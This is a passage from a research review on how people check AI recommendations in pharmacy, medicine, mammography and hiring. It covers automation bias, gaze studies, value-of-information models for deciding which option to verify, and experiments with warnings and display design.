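Pharmacists may have looked longer at the wrong recommendations because most of these were to reject the bottle, rather than because they sensed a mistake. Of the 18 wrong recommendations each pharmacist received, 16 were to reject a bottle that contained the right medicine, while only 22 of the 82 right recommendations were to reject. A recommendation to reject is a good reason to look again whether or not it is correct. The pictures for the wrong recommendations also came from a set that the AI had misidentified, and pills that an AI misidentifies may be harder for people to recognise too.

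Pharmacists often failed to correct the AI after a second look. Without the AI, they accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When it wrongly recommended rejection, they accepted only 86.2% if they could see its certainty and 81.2% if they couldn't. They could see both photos and could usually match such photos without help, so some probably saw that the pills matched but followed the AI's advice anyway.

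Rejecting the bottle may have been sensible caution. Rejecting a good bottle leads to an unnecessary second check, while accepting a bad one could give a patient the wrong medicine. An unsure pharmacist could therefore have rejected the bottle without believing the AI.

The trial provides much less evidence about the more dangerous mistake, approving a wrong medicine, because the AI made it only twice per pharmacist. Pharmacists who could see how certain the AI was rejected 25 of the 30 bottles it wrongly approved (83.3%), and those who could not rejected 23 of 30 (76.7%). Without AI, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles.

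In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians each decided whether to give a drug to 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians could have discovered this error from the results of their own decisions, because the screen showed after each one whether the patient had recovered.

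The drug worked in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and did nothing in the second, which had 118. At the end of each experiment, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100.

| | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
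| Recovery rate without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The researchers define effectiveness as the difference between the two recovery rates, so the right rating was 50 for the working drug and 0 for the useless one. They conclude that physicians let the AI's labels override the evidence.

The evidence was harder to use than it sounds. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 it labeled "less sensitive". At the programmed rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who counted recoveries would think the AI was right, but the gap existed only because they had followed its labels and treated more of the first group. To find the error, they had to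 compare recovery rates among treated patients alone.

Even this comparison would have been uncertain. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about 28 percentage points. A physician who initially trusted the AI could reasonably have kept believing that the groups differed somewhat.

Small numbers don't justify a rating of 67.6 for a useless drug, but physicians may have thought the question asked what percentage of treated patients recovered. That percentage was 70, and the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to it in both experiments. However, 70% of the treated "less sensitive" patients also recovered, and physicians rated the drug much lower for them, so the labels still distorted their judgement.

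Vinas and colleagues didn't track gaze, so they can't tell whether physicians failed to take in the recoveries or gave them too little weight. They accept that following the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. They still think the physicians should have based their ratings of the drug more on the recoveries they saw.

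Deliberately misleading advice may be even harder to resist. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians considered written cases from neurological intensive care with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

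Physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, so they could evidently do so without realising that anyone had tampered with the advice. The number of errors the group caught therefore can't be judged from those two physicians. Hudes reports decisions, not where physicians looked, and we can't tell from these figures whether they overlooked the evidence against the advice or saw it and deferred.

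### How well looking time predicts detection

The fact-checking experiment tested this most directly. Sun and colleagues trained statistical models to predict from eye-tracking data whether a person's answer was right, then tested the models on people whose data they had left out of the training. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time when trained on all the data, and the researchers conclude that gaze predicts accuracy fairly reliably.

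This isn't convincing, because about 79% of the answers were right to begin with, so a model that always predicted a right answer would have done as well. The AUC, used earlier for the mammogram readers, is a better measure. Here it shows how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.41 and 0.62 using eye-tracking data alone, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when the AI's advice was wrong.

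Gaze might predict detection better with more precise measurements. The models used features such as the number of fixations and pupil size across the whole passage of evidence, not time spent on the sentence that exposed the error. They also had few mistakes to learn from, with only about 40 made when the advice was wrong. But in the earlier simulation, how often intensive-care physicians fixated on the AI screen was also not strongly related to how much its advice influenced them.

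The best evidence that looking and detection go together comes from the residents. Those who corrected a wrong suggestion differed from those who didn't mainly in their gaze on the information that contradicted it. They spent 15 seconds longer on the case, but only 2.4 of those seconds on that information, and the difference in total time could have been due to chance. A supervisor who timed each case would therefore learn little about who was likely to catch the error.

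People can look at something for longer and still take less time overall to decide. Pharmacists who saw the AI's certainty looked at the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds, compared with 0.80 for those who saw only the ticks and crosses. Yet they decided faster, except when the AI wrongly recommended rejection.

None of these studies shows that looking longer causes people to detect more errors. The residents chose how long to look, so their knowledge could explain both the long looks and the right diagnoses. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers varied the evidence card, which could have helped people by describing what fluid looks like, even if the extra looking time had no effect. To isolate the effect of looking, an experimenter would have to assign viewing times at random, for example by showing the decisive evidence for either two seconds or six, and then ask people what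 they noticed.

The snack experiments suggest that spending extra time looking at a wrong candidate could make a reviewer more likely to accept it, unless they spend that time on the feature that doesn't match.

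## Whether checking the top-ranked option first is a mistake

Reviewers who mostly check the top-ranked option may be biased towards the system's advice, or they may be using limited time sensibly. Gaze records can't distinguish these explanations, because reviewers would look at the top of the list for a long time in either case. A better test is how much a different check would have improved the decision.

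### What a single check is worth

Tolpin and Shimony (2011), in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, express the value of information as a formula. They apply it to a search program, but it suits a reviewer's checks too:

value of a check = expected payoff of the best choice after the check − expected payoff of the best choice before it − cost of the check

A check can have several results, so the first term is an average over them. In the three examples below, checks are never wrong and take no time or effort.

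Suppose exactly one of ten candidates is the match. Candidate one has a 70% chance of being the match, candidate two has 12%, and the other eight share 18%. A reviewer who checks nothing should pick candidate one and will be right 70% of the time.

If the reviewer checks candidate one and finds it wrong, candidate two's chance of being the match rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.30 = 40%. Picking candidate two in those cases raises overall accuracy to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82. If the reviewer checks candidate two instead, it is the match 12% of the time. Otherwise the reviewer accepts candidate one without checking it, which is right in another 70% of all cases, so accuracy is again 0.82.

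Checking candidate one is no worse than checking candidate two, and much better than checking candidate seven. If the last eight candidates are equally likely, checking any one of them raises accuracy only to about 0.72. A reviewer who chose candidates just because they were unopened would waste most of their checks.

Candidates one and two are no longer tied if the reviewer can decline to choose. Suppose a correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and sending the case on without a choice earns nothing. Candidates one and two have the same chances as before, but there is now a 10% chance that the match isn't on the list. Under this scoring, a candidate is worth accepting only if its chance of being right is above two-thirds.

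| Candidate checked | What the reviewer then does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts candidate one | 0.70 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.10 |
| One | Accepts it if right, otherwise sends the case on | 0.70 |
| Two | Accepts it if right, otherwise accepts candidate one | 0.12 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.46 |

Checking candidate one is worth 0.60 points, compared with 0.36 for candidate two. This gap comes from the penalty for a wrong choice. The 10% chance that the match is absent doesn't contribute, since both payoffs would stay the same if the match were always on the list. If the penalty were below two-thirds of a point, a reviewer who had ruled out candidate one would do best to guess candidate two, and the two checks would again be worth the same.

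Many ranked lists have no single right answer. In hiring, for example, each applicant has some value to the employer, and the aim is to find the best one. Suppose the system estimates the top applicant's value at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another applicant's at 8 with a standard deviation of 4. If the two values are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain from checking one applicant is:

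gain = s × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here s is the standard deviation for the applicant being checked, and z is the gap between the two estimates divided by s. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z.

top applicant: z = 2 ÷ 1 = 2, gain = 1 × (0.0540 − 2 × 0.02275) ≈ 0.01

other applicant: z = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, gain = 4 × (0.3521 − 0.5 × 0.3085) ≈ 0.79

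Checking the top applicant would change the employer's decision only about 2% of the time, because that applicant would have to turn out worse than 8, the other applicant's estimated score. Checking the other applicant would change it about 31% of the time. The gap between the estimates is two points either way, so the difference arises only because the other applicant's estimate is more uncertain.

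Starting at the top is therefore sensible for a fingerprint list but wasteful for this hiring list. Finding that people look mostly at the top-ranked option can't establish a bias without an estimate of how useful the other checks would have been.

### Which option to check first

Reviewers can often check several options and stop when they find one that is good enough. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out the best order for this kind of search. In its model, each closed box contains an unknown reward. The searcher pays a fee to open a box and keeps only the best reward found.

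Weitzman gives every box a "reservation price". If the searcher already held a reward worth exactly that much, opening the box would gain them, on average, just enough to cover its cost. When there is no delay in learning what a box contains, the reservation price z is the number that satisfies:

cost of opening the box = expected value of (reward − z), counting it as zero when the reward is below z

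The searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

If checking either job applicant subtracts 0.5 points, the reservation price is about 9.8 for the top-ranked applicant and 11.1 for the lower-ranked one, so the employer should check the lower-ranked applicant first. If that applicant turns out to be worth more than 9.8, which happens about a third of the time, the employer can stop.

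Weitzman gives an example in which the less valuable option should come first. A company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Allowing for interest, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. Yet the company does slightly better by starting with the second (56.3 compared with 55.9), because it can stop if the second saves 240 and can still develop the first if the second fails.

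When the search is for a single object, the rule is much simpler. The searcher should start with the option that has the highest chance of success per minute of checking. If every fingerprint takes equally long to compare, that is candidate one. But if candidate one takes ten minutes to check and candidate two takes one, the reviewer should start with candidate two, because its chance of success per minute is 12%, compared with 7% for candidate one.

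The effort a check takes depends partly on what the system supplies with its recommendation. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI judges whether there's a way through a maze. If it draws its route, a person can follow the line much faster than they could solve the maze. A system that gives evidence only for its first choice makes that choice easier to check, which is another legitimate reason to start at the top. But a person who finds that the route runs through a wall still doesn't know whether another route exists, just as a reviewer who rejects the first candidate still doesn't know where the match is.

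When a reviewer can check only three of ten candidates, Weitzman's rule doesn't determine which three to check, although it gives the right order once the reviewer has chosen them. The rule also assumes that the rewards are independent, so opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Weitzman expected that, other things being equal, it would be better to start with a box that does reveal something about the others, but he found no simple rule for such cases.

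### Accepting an option without checking it

The rule also assumes that the searcher has to open a box before taking what's inside. But reviewers of AI recommendations can usually accept the top-ranked option without checking it, which is the behaviour that worries researchers who study automation bias.

Doval (2017) drops this assumption in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. In one of her examples, a student has offers from two schools and can visit either one at a cost of 0.25. School A has a 25% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of being worth 2 and a 25% chance of being worth 5. School B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. If the student had to visit a school before accepting it, they would visit A first under Weitzman's rule.

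If the student can accept a school unseen, visiting B first is better. If B is worth 0, the student accepts A without a visit. If B is worth 3, the student visits A to see whether it's worth 5. This plan has an expected payoff of about 2.63, compared with 2.56 for the best plan that starts with A and 2.50 for accepting A without visiting either. So it can be rational to check another option first and then accept the favourite unchecked.

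According to Doval, checking the favourite is worthwhile if:

cost of the check < expected value of (best alternative − favourite), counting it as zero when the favourite is better

The only reason to check the favourite is that it might turn out to be worse than the alternative. If the other job applicant were known to be worth 8, the right-hand side for the top applicant would be the 0.01 calculated earlier, so even a very quick check probably wouldn't be worthwhile.

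Letting people skip checks also makes the best plan much harder to find. In Doval's example with three schools, the best school to visit second depends on what the student found at the first, so no order fixed in advance can be best. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly when there are many options. We therefore shouldn't expect reviewers to follow the best plan, and starting at the top may be a reasonable shortcut for people who can't calculate it.

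### Random samples of low-ranked items

All these calculations assume the system's probabilities are correct. To find out how many good items the system has ranked low, someone has to check low-ranked items even when each one is unlikely to be worth the effort on its own.

Suppose a system sets aside 10,000 items as unimportant, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no misses. To calculate the 95% upper bound on the miss rate r, we look for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

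(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The miss rate could therefore still be about 1%, or around 100 missed items. (A common shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide 3 by the sample size.) To lower the bound to about ten missed items, the reviewer would have to check roughly a quarter of the 10,000 items without finding a miss.

When software sorts documents for disclosure in a court case, lawyers use an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software discarded and count the relevant ones. How serious it is to miss 100 relevant documents depends on how many the software found. If it found 900, it missed a tenth of the total, but if it found only 100, it missed half.

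The sample has to be random. If the reviewer instead checks the 300 items just below the cut-off, they will probably find more misses, because a good ranking tends to put the items it wrongly excluded close to the cut-off. But they can't use that result to estimate how many misses are in the other 9,700 items.

Someone reviewing a list of ten candidates can't sample 300 of them, but an organisation could collect that sample over 300 lists by reserving one check on each for a randomly chosen low-ranked candidate. These checks would rarely change a decision, so they would look like a poor use of time to the reviewer. They would mainly benefit the organisation, which would learn whether reviewers can safely ignore the bottom of the list.

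An organisation with several AI systems can also decide which ones to sample most. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a fixed budget of human checks among tasks when the AI's reliability on each is unknown. If the reliability were known, the number of checks for each task should be proportional to:

√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per check)

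Difficulty here means how much people's answers vary after allowing for what the AI can predict. Across the 68 questions in one survey, it ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If all the questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the hardest should get about three times as many human answers as the easiest.

Ye and colleagues' method estimates the difficulties as the answers come in. In the survey, it matched the accuracy of dividing the budget equally while using up to 4.5% fewer human answers. In a simulation, it used up to 22.7% fewer. But they designed it to estimate averages accurately, not to catch individual errors.

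### Whether people search where they expect to gain most

People might start at the top because they expect better options there or because it takes less effort. In *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) separated these explanations by telling some participants that the order was random. The experiment used invented products and did not involve AI.

Each of the 961 participants chose a product from a list of ten, and repeated the task ten times with new products. A product's value was the sum of two bonuses. The first was visible and averaged 20 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The second averaged 40, with a standard deviation of 12, and participants had to pay one point to reveal it. They received $1 for every 400 points.

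One group saw the products in random order and knew it. A second group also saw them in random order but wasn't told. For the third group, products with larger hidden bonuses tended to be nearer the top, and participants had to discover this themselves.

All three groups favoured products near the top. In both groups with a random order, moving a product down one place made people less likely to open it, by as much as cutting its visible bonus by 0.3 points. With the informative order, the effect was equivalent to 0.55 points. So more than half of the preference for the top remained when rank meant nothing and participants knew it. Fong and colleagues attribute this part to search costs, which include the effort of scrolling and the habit of reading downwards. The rest seems to come from what people had learned about the ranking.

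That learning was gradual. In the first task, the groups did not differ in how strongly they favoured the top. After that, in the group with the informative order, the hidden bonus of the product that people opened first rose by about 0.3 points per task. These participants were right to pay more attention to the top, and they earned more points as a result.

Participants did worse on the rest of the problem. When rank is meaningless, the first product to open under Weitzman's rule is the one with the largest visible bonus, but people who knew the order was random opened it first in only 44% of tasks.

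They also seem to have stopped too soon. With these bonuses and costs, participants who knew that rank was uninformative should have stopped only once their best total exceeded the largest visible bonus among the unopened products by at least 52 points. The first product would have met that threshold in about a fifth of tasks, but participants stopped after one product in at least half. They lost little by doing so, because opening a second product after an average first result would have added about 3 points, worth less than a cent.

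In a second study, the researchers ranked better products first for a period, then switched to a random order without telling participants, who kept favouring the top for several tasks. Reviewers might similarly keep trusting an AI system after its rankings got worse. They might also take longer to notice, because participants saw the value of every product they opened, whereas a reviewer who never opens low-ranked candidates gets no evidence about what they are missing.

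### Matching the effort to the stakes

People describe their own checking of AI in similar terms. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). The users said they checked more when a task mattered and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. One said they examined a system's work at first, then delegated to it once it had done well.

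This roughly fits value-of-information reasoning, since a check is worth less when a mistake is unlikely or would do little harm. But not everyone chose deliberately. One user said that when very busy, they might not even realise they had stopped thinking about what the AI was doing. Others noticed only after something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then tested 36 people on programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a "silent" defect, which the automatic tests didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

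Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. If people stop checking when they feel confident, these participants would have had little reason to keep checking.

How much people expected to gain from checking may have depended heavily on their most recent experience. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with a correct program came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task. If the difference is real, participants were reacting to the last result, though the agent's overall error rate would have been a better guide.

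### When skipping a check suits the reviewer but not the employer

A reviewer can also skip checks for sound reasons and still do harm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and who chooses how much effort to put into checking the AI's output. If the worker delegates, the chance of success is:

p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

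In this formula, p_a is the chance that the AI gets the task right and p_w is the chance that the worker does. The function φ(s) is the chance that a check with effort s exposes an AI error. If it does, the worker redoes the task. More effort exposes more errors, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before.

In one of their examples, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, while failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The employer also loses an amount equal to 30% of the worker's effort. The table assumes that the worker loses 2.5 by doing the task by hand.

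| | By hand | Delegated to the AI, no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 75% | 65% |
| Payoff to the worker | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Payoff to the employer | 6.75 | 4.9 |

The worker gains from delegating, while the employer loses. A worker who is good at spotting AI errors would delegate and check, but one who is bad at it would find even a brief check not worth the effort. This worker isn't biased towards the AI and knows exactly how often it fails.

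Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in behaviour. If doing the task by hand costs only 1, a worker just below a certain level of checking skill does every task by hand, while a worker just above it delegates every task and checks well enough to catch about 35% of the AI's errors. An employer who saw only their behaviour might think one diligent and the other careless, though they are almost equally skilled and succeed about equally often (75% and 74%).

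The model shows that people could check too little without being biased, but it doesn't estimate how many people do so for this reason. It also doesn't include a ranked list, so it addresses how much to check but not which option to check first.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues come closer to the question of what to check. In their model, a decision-maker can ask an adviser to propose one of many options, but the adviser has its own interests and may misreport how good the option is. The adviser could be a shopping site that lists its most profitable products first.

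Checking the proposal can save a lot of work. If only one option among thousands is any good, finding it by search would take many inspections, while checking an honest proposal takes only one. The decision-maker can also encourage honesty by committing in advance to reject any proposal that fails the check.

But checking only the proposal can work very badly in other cases, such as when checks are so burdensome that choosing without one would be better. Ignoring the adviser can be just as bad. When the advice is free, a decision-maker who works out in advance which of the two policies is better on average is guaranteed at least a third of the best achievable payoff. This guarantee is weak, but it holds even if the adviser's interests are as bad as possible for the decision-maker.

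### When checks and rankings are wrong

The calculations for the list of ten candidates assumed that a check is never wrong. The first reviewer in the signal detection example, however, rejects 60% of wrong candidates and 10% of right ones. If this reviewer has to pick someone, checking candidate one raises accuracy from 70% to only 70.2%, whereas an infallible check would raise it to 82%. Checking candidate two doesn't raise this reviewer's accuracy at all.

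If the reviewer can send the case on, and a wrong choice loses 2 points, checking candidate one is still worth 0.29 points (down from 0.60), while checking candidate two is worth only 0.08 (down from 0.36). Fallible checks reduce the value of checking unlikely candidates more because most apparent matches among them are false. When candidate two seems to match, it has only a 23% chance of being a real match. A reviewer who accepted candidate two whenever it seemed to match would do worse than one who checked nothing.

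The system's probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose the system reports a 70% chance for candidate one, but the real chance is 55%. Accepting it unchecked then loses 0.35 points on average, while checking it earns 0.55, so the check is worth 0.90 points. A reviewer who believed the system would value the check at 0.60 and skip it if checking deducted 0.70. Similarly, if the top job applicant's value were as uncertain as the other's, checking either applicant would gain 0.79.

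The problem is worse when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the system. Huang and colleagues' model leaves this out because it assumes that a worker who redoes a task succeeds or fails regardless of what the AI produced. But in the fingerprint lists, the resemblance that puts a wrong print first may also fool the examiner.

Suppose the reviewer rejects only 20% of wrong prints ranked first but still rejects 60% of those ranked lower. Checking candidate one is then worth about 0.05 points, less than the 0.08 for candidate two. Starting at the top is now a slight mistake, even though candidate one is still by far the most likely match.

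## Whether changing the display or the instructions changes what reviewers check and catch

If people miss errors because they look in the wrong places, getting them to look in the right places should help them catch more. Researchers have tried to do this by changing how a system presents its output or what they tell people about the system beforehand. People may keep checking the same things despite the change, or they may check different things and still catch no more errors. The studies below mostly measured what people checked by clicks, pages opened, sentences read or response times rather than gaze.

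### Showing the marks after an unaided search

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) varied when computer-aided detection (CAD) marks appeared. People with no medical training looked at mammograms and pressed one of two keys to report whether each showed cancer. Each person saw 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The CAD mark, a red box, surrounded the cancer in 60 of these 100 images, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. A quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box.

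In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In another, participants first answered without help, then could ask to see any boxes before answering again. In the last, they also answered first without help, but then always saw any boxes before answering again.

| Experiment | When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (19 people) | At once | 26% | 30% |
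| 1 (19 people) | On request | 32% | 17% |
| 2 (20 people) | At once | 29% | No significant difference |
| 2 (20 people) | After an unaided search | 21% | No significant difference |

When the boxes were optional, people asked for them on only 34% of images. They asked about as often on images with a cancer as on images without one, so they weren't good at asking for help where they needed it. When they asked, they missed about as many cancers as when the boxes appeared immediately, and they were more likely to accept a box on a cancer-free image. The false-alarm rate therefore seems to be lower because people didn't see most of the boxes, not because they judged them better.

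Always showing the boxes after an unaided search worked better. People missed far fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, although they missed more when it was in the right place (11%, up from 6%). They took 1.25 seconds over the first answer and 0.52 seconds over the second, so they don't seem to have searched the image again after the box appeared.

A box that appears later can't end the first search early, which may be why wrong boxes did less harm when they appeared later. But people may search less carefully if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did with no CAD.

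Kunar's participants also never had to mark where the cancer was, so someone who mistook healthy tissue in a misplaced box for a cancer would get credit for finding the real one elsewhere. This probably happened sometimes, because people missed fewer cancers with a misplaced box than with no box. Such mistakes don't easily explain why the delay helped, though, since the delay didn't make people significantly more likely to accept a box on a cancer-free image.

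### Warning people that the marks can be wrong

A warning might make people search more thoroughly even if the marks stay on the display. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested this in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, using three similar experiments with 40 people each. Half of the participants read a message about the benefits of the marks, and the other half read a warning.

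The mild warning was that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The strong warning was that the boxes were often wrong and that participants should ignore them. The table compares the people who read a warning with those who read about the benefits.

| | Mild warning, target in 50% of images | Strong warning, target in 50% of images | Strong warning, target in 10% of images |
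|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, box in the wrong place | No clear difference | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Misses, no box | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| False alarms, box on an image with no target | No clear difference | Fewer | Fewer |

The strong warning mainly reduced commission errors, in which people accepted a box that marked nothing. It also reduced omission errors caused by misplaced boxes, but only when half the images contained a cancer. The evidence for that reduction was weak (p = 0.04).

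People did not seem to search for longer after the strong warning. In the experiment where the warning reduced both kinds of error, people who read it took an average of 1.60 seconds per image, compared with 1.74 for those who read about the benefits. The people who were warned may have looked in different places, or looked in the same places and given the box less weight.

People also didn't fully obey the instruction to ignore the boxes. They still missed fewer cancers when the box was correct, about as few as people who were told to use the boxes. So the experiments don't show what would happen if people really ignored the system.

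The advice to ignore the boxes was also better in the experiment where a tenth of the images contained a cancer than in the one where half did. Many more boxes fell on cancer-free images, so only 60 of 305 boxes surrounded a cancer, compared with 60 of 105.

None of the experiments had a group that read neither message, so it is unclear whether the strong warning reduced errors or the instruction to use the boxes increased them. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to add a warning.

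### Saying nothing when the system finds nothing

A box on the image draws the eye and hides some of the tissue. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram. Its four experiments involved different groups, 152 people in total. In two of them, a message appeared only when the system suspected a cancer, and in the other two, every image had a message.

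| | Message when the system suspected a cancer | Message otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| Experiment 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| Experiment 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| Experiment 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap in miss rates between cancers the system had flagged and those it had not was wider. Participants had seen examples beforehand and could have worked out that no message meant the system had found nothing, so "Cancer Absent" gave them no new information. As with Chun and Larrick's rank labels, stating something people could already infer seems to have changed their choices.

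The messages also weren't equally reliable. The system flagged 110 of the 300 images, and only 20 of those contained a cancer, so "Cancer Present" was right about 18% of the time. Of the 190 images it didn't flag, 180 were free of cancer, so "Cancer Absent" was right about 95% of the time. People had good reason to search a little less after reading "Cancer Absent", though ten of the 30 cancers were in those images.

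People missed the fewest cancers when the system showed "Cancer Present" on suspected cases and nothing on the rest. False alarms didn't differ between the four versions, although in general people made more of them when the system flagged an image. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the "Cancer Present" version in clinics, but the case for its wording is weaker than the case for showing nothing on the other images. When the only message was "Cancer Likely", people missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which the researchers can't explain. This may have made "Cancer Present" look better than it is.

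The researchers had expected people to search more thoroughly when there was no message, but they analysed only the answers. People may instead have searched just as thoroughly with or without the message, and been more willing to say "cancer" without it.

### Warnings and responsibility in hiring

In a hiring experiment, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023, *Check the box!*) recorded both what people opened and what they decided. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job.

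A dashboard gave an overview of the applicants with the system's ratings. Participants could click through to each applicant's profile, then to details of their education, abilities and personality, and finally to the transcript of a chatbot interview. For each job, the system overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. These errors were visible only in the profiles.

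A control group of 28 learned how the dashboard worked. Another 33 also read that similar systems had made errors, along with an instruction to check all the relevant information. The other 32 read that they were responsible for the decision under European data-protection law and would have to justify it afterwards. The table sums the averages for all the pages below the overview.

| | Control | Warned of errors | Made responsible |
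|---|---|---|---|
| Time, first job | 310 s | 231 s | 286 s |
| Time, second job | 344 s | 337 s | 334 s |
| Clicks, first job | 42 | 58 | 48 |
| Clicks, second job | 44 | 59 | 49 |
| Pages visited, first job | 17 | 26 | 20 |
| Pages visited, second job | 18 | 26 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (out of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

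The warned group opened about 50% more pages than the control group but spent no more time on them in total. They averaged about nine seconds a page on the first job, compared with 18 in the control group, and 13 seconds on the second, compared with 19. The warning seems to have made people check more pages less thoroughly.

Only some of the differences were statistically significant. The warned group opened more of the detailed pages for the first job. For the second, they opened more of the chatbot transcripts and spent more time on them. The responsible group felt more responsible than the others, but their checking did not differ significantly from the control group's.

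Neither instruction significantly improved the choices, but people who opened more pages tended to choose better. The correlation between detailed pages visited and suitable applicants chosen was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. This may be because careful people do both, in which case persuading someone else to open more pages wouldn't necessarily help.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Even if the whole correlation for the first job were causal, the extra pages that the warned group opened would have raised its average score by only about a quarter of an applicant. The observed gain was 0.29, with a margin of error of about 0.4. All three groups averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement.

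Participants could make commission errors on the overrated applicants and an omission error on the underrated one. The score combines the two, so a warning that helped with only one kind of error could have gone unnoticed. The warned group rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs (4.26 versus 3.72 out of 5), though the warned group's decisions were not measurably better.

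Kupfer and colleagues also varied the overview. Half the participants saw one matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent about 40% less time on the overview. The two groups used the other pages similarly and chose about equally well.

### Putting the decisive evidence first

Another approach is to make checking easier. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, used a language model to order sentences of evidence so that a reader would quickly have enough to judge a claim. For example, to check whether the album "Telos" is by a band formed in New York City, a reader needs one sentence that names the band and another that gives the city where it formed. A second sentence naming the band would add nothing, so the model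 chooses each new sentence based on those it has already chosen.

Five people with a background in computer science judged claims in two ways. With ranked evidence, they revealed one sentence at a time and stopped when they had seen enough. With selected evidence, they saw a fixed set of sentences that a model had chosen and couldn't ask for more.

| | Ranked evidence | Selected evidence |
|---|---|---|
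| Sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Read more than necessary | 10% | 35% |
| Judged the claim correctly | 94% | 74% |
| Judged it wrongly | 1% | 3% |
| Couldn't decide | 5% | 23% |

People read about a third fewer sentences and reached a correct verdict much more often. But nearly all the improvement came from cases they would otherwise have been unable to decide. When they reached a verdict, they were right 99% of the time with ranked evidence (94 out of 95) and 96% of the time with selected evidence (74 out of 77).

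The order of the sentences may not have been the main reason. If the model had left out a sentence they needed, people with selected evidence couldn't see it, while people with ranked evidence could keep reading to find it. To test the order alone, the researchers could have given everyone all the sentences and shuffled them for one group.

This method therefore addressed something close to an omission error, in which the system leaves out evidence. It had little chance to reduce commission errors, because participants weren't checking a verdict the AI had already given and they rarely made wrong decisions.

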